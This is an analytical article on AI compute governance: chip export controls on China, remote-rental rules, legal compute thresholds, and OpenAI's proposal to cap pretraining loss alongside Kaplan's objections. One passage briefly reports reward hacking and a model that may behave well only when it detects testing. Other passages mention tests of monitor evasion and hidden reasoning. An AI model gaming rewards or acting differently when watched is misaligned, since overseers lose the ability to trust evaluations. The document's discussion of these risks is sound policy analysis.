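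The US government has meanwhile relaxed its controls on older chips. Since 15 January 2026, officials have judged applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming they should be refused. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, sellers must certify, among other things, that enough chips remain for American buyers and that they have safeguards against remote use by others. By that date, most spending on AI chips had moved to the newer Blackwell generation. The government raised the limit as chips improved, as it did in the 1990s, but this time it still reviews each sale.

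#### Renting chips abroad

Until late 2026, the easiest way around the controls was to rent computing power abroad. A licence requirement for exporting chips does not apply to a Chinese engineer who sends a training job over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The Commerce Department then issued a rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

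The rule is too new to have shown any results, but *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

By a rough calculation, people who download Moonshot's models would be an average of eight months behind the closed frontier if the company released a new model every year, compared with five months if it released one every six months. In the last weeks before a new release, they would be about 14 months behind instead of about eight. This assumes that each model starts two months behind, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, and falls further behind until its successor arrives. The real effect could be larger, since a company with less compute might also start further behind. It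 could be smaller if Chinese chips improve or another company publishes a model first, although DeepSeek and Z.ai are subject to the same rule.

#### Efficiency under restriction

Chinese developers have achieved a lot with little compute. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 after a training run that was probably about an eleventh as large. The controls may have partly backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to be efficient, as some people argue. But American developers also have good reasons to save compute, and Anthropic seems to have been just as keen on efficiency even though no law limited its supply. A company that has learned to train well on few chips could also do more if it had more of them.

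Several signs, including Moonshot's reported estimate, suggest that access to chips still limits these companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. An Introl article cites data suggesting that the gap in computing power between the United States and China has widened under the controls. Introl sells services to data centres, so its article is a weak source, and the gap would probably have grown without the controls because American companies increased their spending so fast.

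Differences in funding also complicate the comparison. Anthropic's computing bill for a single quarter of 2026, almost $10 billion by You's figures, was about 95 times Z.ai's revenue for the whole of 2025. Even without export controls, Z.ai could not have afforded nearly as many chips, so nobody can say how much of the lag in Chinese models comes from the controls.

As a rough estimate from the delay formula, a Chinese developer reaches each capability about six and a half months later if the controls double what it pays for each operation and the cost of training falls 3.6-fold a year. If it can rent chips abroad at the market price, there is no delay. By this reasoning, the controls did little to raise the cost of a single training run before November 2026. They did more to limit the total number of chips a company could use for experiments and for serving customers.

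Chip controls have not denied China any capability for long. They have done better at delaying China, though probably only by months and with help from the difference in budgets. The November rule also moves the policy towards conditions on use, which may work better. American officials cannot take back a chip that has reached Shenzhen, but they can ask a data centre in Malaysia to end a contract and refuse it new chips if it does not. This works only while Malaysian data centres want American chips more than they want Chinese customers.

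### Compute thresholds in law

Governments use compute thresholds for a more modest purpose, to decide which models to examine. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer then has to test it for serious dangers and report incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same number.

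Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models fell below the US compute threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, added that many took far less compute. The compute count includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, as backslashN notes, so Anthropic did not simply move compute to an uncounted stage. Epoch AI's estimates for other models are consistent with this.

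| Model | Training compute | Over 10²⁵? | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | About 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Not disclosed | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | About 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but if it is right, one of the best models of 2025 fell below the US threshold, and an open-weight model that nearly matched it six months later fell below the European one. Kaplan expects the problem to get worse. He thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his article.

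The US threshold still has some effect, because SB 53 requires any developer that has trained one model above 10²⁶ FLOPs to publish a safety framework. Anthropic's and OpenAI's largest models may well exceed that level. But the law's requirements for individual models do not cover those below the threshold, which can be more capable than last year's largest. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish as saying that relying on 10²⁶ alone left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

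#### Lowering or indexing the number

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that lawmakers lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently. He considers that reasonable.

A single cut soon goes out of date. If a threshold T was right at the start and methods need g times less compute each year, the number that catches the same level of performance after t years is:

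T / gᵗ

The table shows what that implies for a threshold of 10²⁶ three years after it was set in late 2023. The last column uses the October 2026 rental price of H100s.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Equivalent threshold in late 2026 | Cost of a run that size |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $8 million |
| 2.7-fold | 5 × 10²⁴ | $3.8 million |
| 6-fold | 5 × 10²³ | $340,000 |
| 10-fold | 10²³ | $74,000 |

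Anthropic's proposal roughly matches the slowest rate. At the faster rates, a government would have to supervise university departments to keep monitoring the same capabilities. It could exempt small developers, as SB 53 partly does, but then it would miss some models with those capabilities.

Lawmakers could also index the threshold, so that it changes without a new law. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them to performance. The AI Act already requires the European Commission to adjust its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and California must review its definitions every year.

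But a threshold can be indexed upwards or downwards. If it rises with the largest training runs, regulators always have a short list of companies to watch, but older capabilities are no longer covered. Officials did this with the 1990s limits, raising them to whatever level they thought they could still control. If the threshold instead falls with algorithmic progress, it keeps covering the same capability, and regulators have to watch more and more people. They have to choose between the two whatever formula they use. Indexing upwards can work for monitoring the frontier, which is the only thing thresholds have done fairly well.

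### OpenAI's proposal to limit loss

A regulator could instead measure what training produces. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss, the error in predicting text before post-training begins. For a text of n tokens, the loss is:

L = −(1/n) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity, the other common measure, is e^L. A loss of 0.76 gives a perplexity of about 2.1, which means the model's uncertainty at each token is about the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

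Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's practice of checking what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's expectation that major new capabilities will appear when the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70.

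Such a limit would apply almost immediately. OpenAI's unreleased model of November 2026 had reached a loss of 0.732. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast as between 2022 and 2025. At that pace the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. The trend may be partly an artefact, because the test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code. Toby Ord raised this concern, but Mowshowitz (2026) doubts it in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

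The main advantage of a loss limit is that it still applies when better algorithms let a developer reach the same loss, such as 0.70, with a tenth of the compute. The limit also gives a warning before reinforcement learning starts. Its drawback is that an inspector needs the developer's cooperation to measure loss, whereas a large cluster can be found from its electricity use.

#### Kaplan's objections

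Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
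| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the much more capable o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet each had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A government that tracked only loss would have concluded that AI was not improving.

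Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is by changing how training ends, or by training the model partly on some task other than predicting the next token. Customers do not pay for low loss, so a developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. To get a worse score on a broad capability index, it would have to make a worse product or lie. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the crude example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity. They think auditors would catch obvious tricks like this, but that in some cases it would be unclear what counts as cheating.

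Even honestly reported losses are hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 400 tokens with an average loss of 0.5. Both have a total loss of 200 and predict the passage equally well, but the second looks much better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. This is fairly easy to fix by giving every company the same test text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

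Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous because flaws in the rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He supports this with results from four Claude models that went through post-training together. The score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. This evidence is thin, and 机器之心 reports that Kaplan concedes this. The largest model was also the best at noticing that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well only for the test. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

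The first objection seems decisive against using loss alone, but Pachocki asked for limits based on loss "and other measurements", and he listed as a weakness that loss does not capture the effects of later training. Larsen and his co-authors support the proposal despite its faults. They are more concerned about an "overhang" of better methods that companies would keep discovering but not use for larger runs. If somebody stole those methods or a company broke the agreement, much of the lost progress could return quickly.

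While the leaders waited at the limit, the cost of reaching it would keep falling for everyone else, so the agreement would need more members every year. Larsen and his co-authors would therefore also restrict research on better pre-training methods, which would be difficult to police for the same reasons as in the MIRI draft.

#### Watching the developer

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research is done by AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies and test unreleased models. Testing before release matters because a check at release comes late. In August 2026, Anthropic already had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2's 0.237, and it released Fable 5.2 later. Kaplan also supports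 a waiting period between finishing a new model and using it for AI research.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes measuring how each company divides its compute. Independent auditors would verify the figures, and companies would limit the share they use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. The proposal returns to measuring compute, but it counts a company's total over months instead of the size of one training run. More efficient training would not get a developer under such a limit, because compute saved on one model still counts when the developer uses it for the next experiment.

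All these measures depend on knowing which companies to inspect, and a company that has not joined an agreement will not volunteer its loss or its accounts. Governments would still need a simple trigger for inspection that they can check from outside, such as the number of chips a company owns or rents. That would work for a company the size of Anthropic, but a trigger low enough to cover the next company that trains a model like Kimi K2.5 for a few million dollars would also cover thousands of ordinary businesses.
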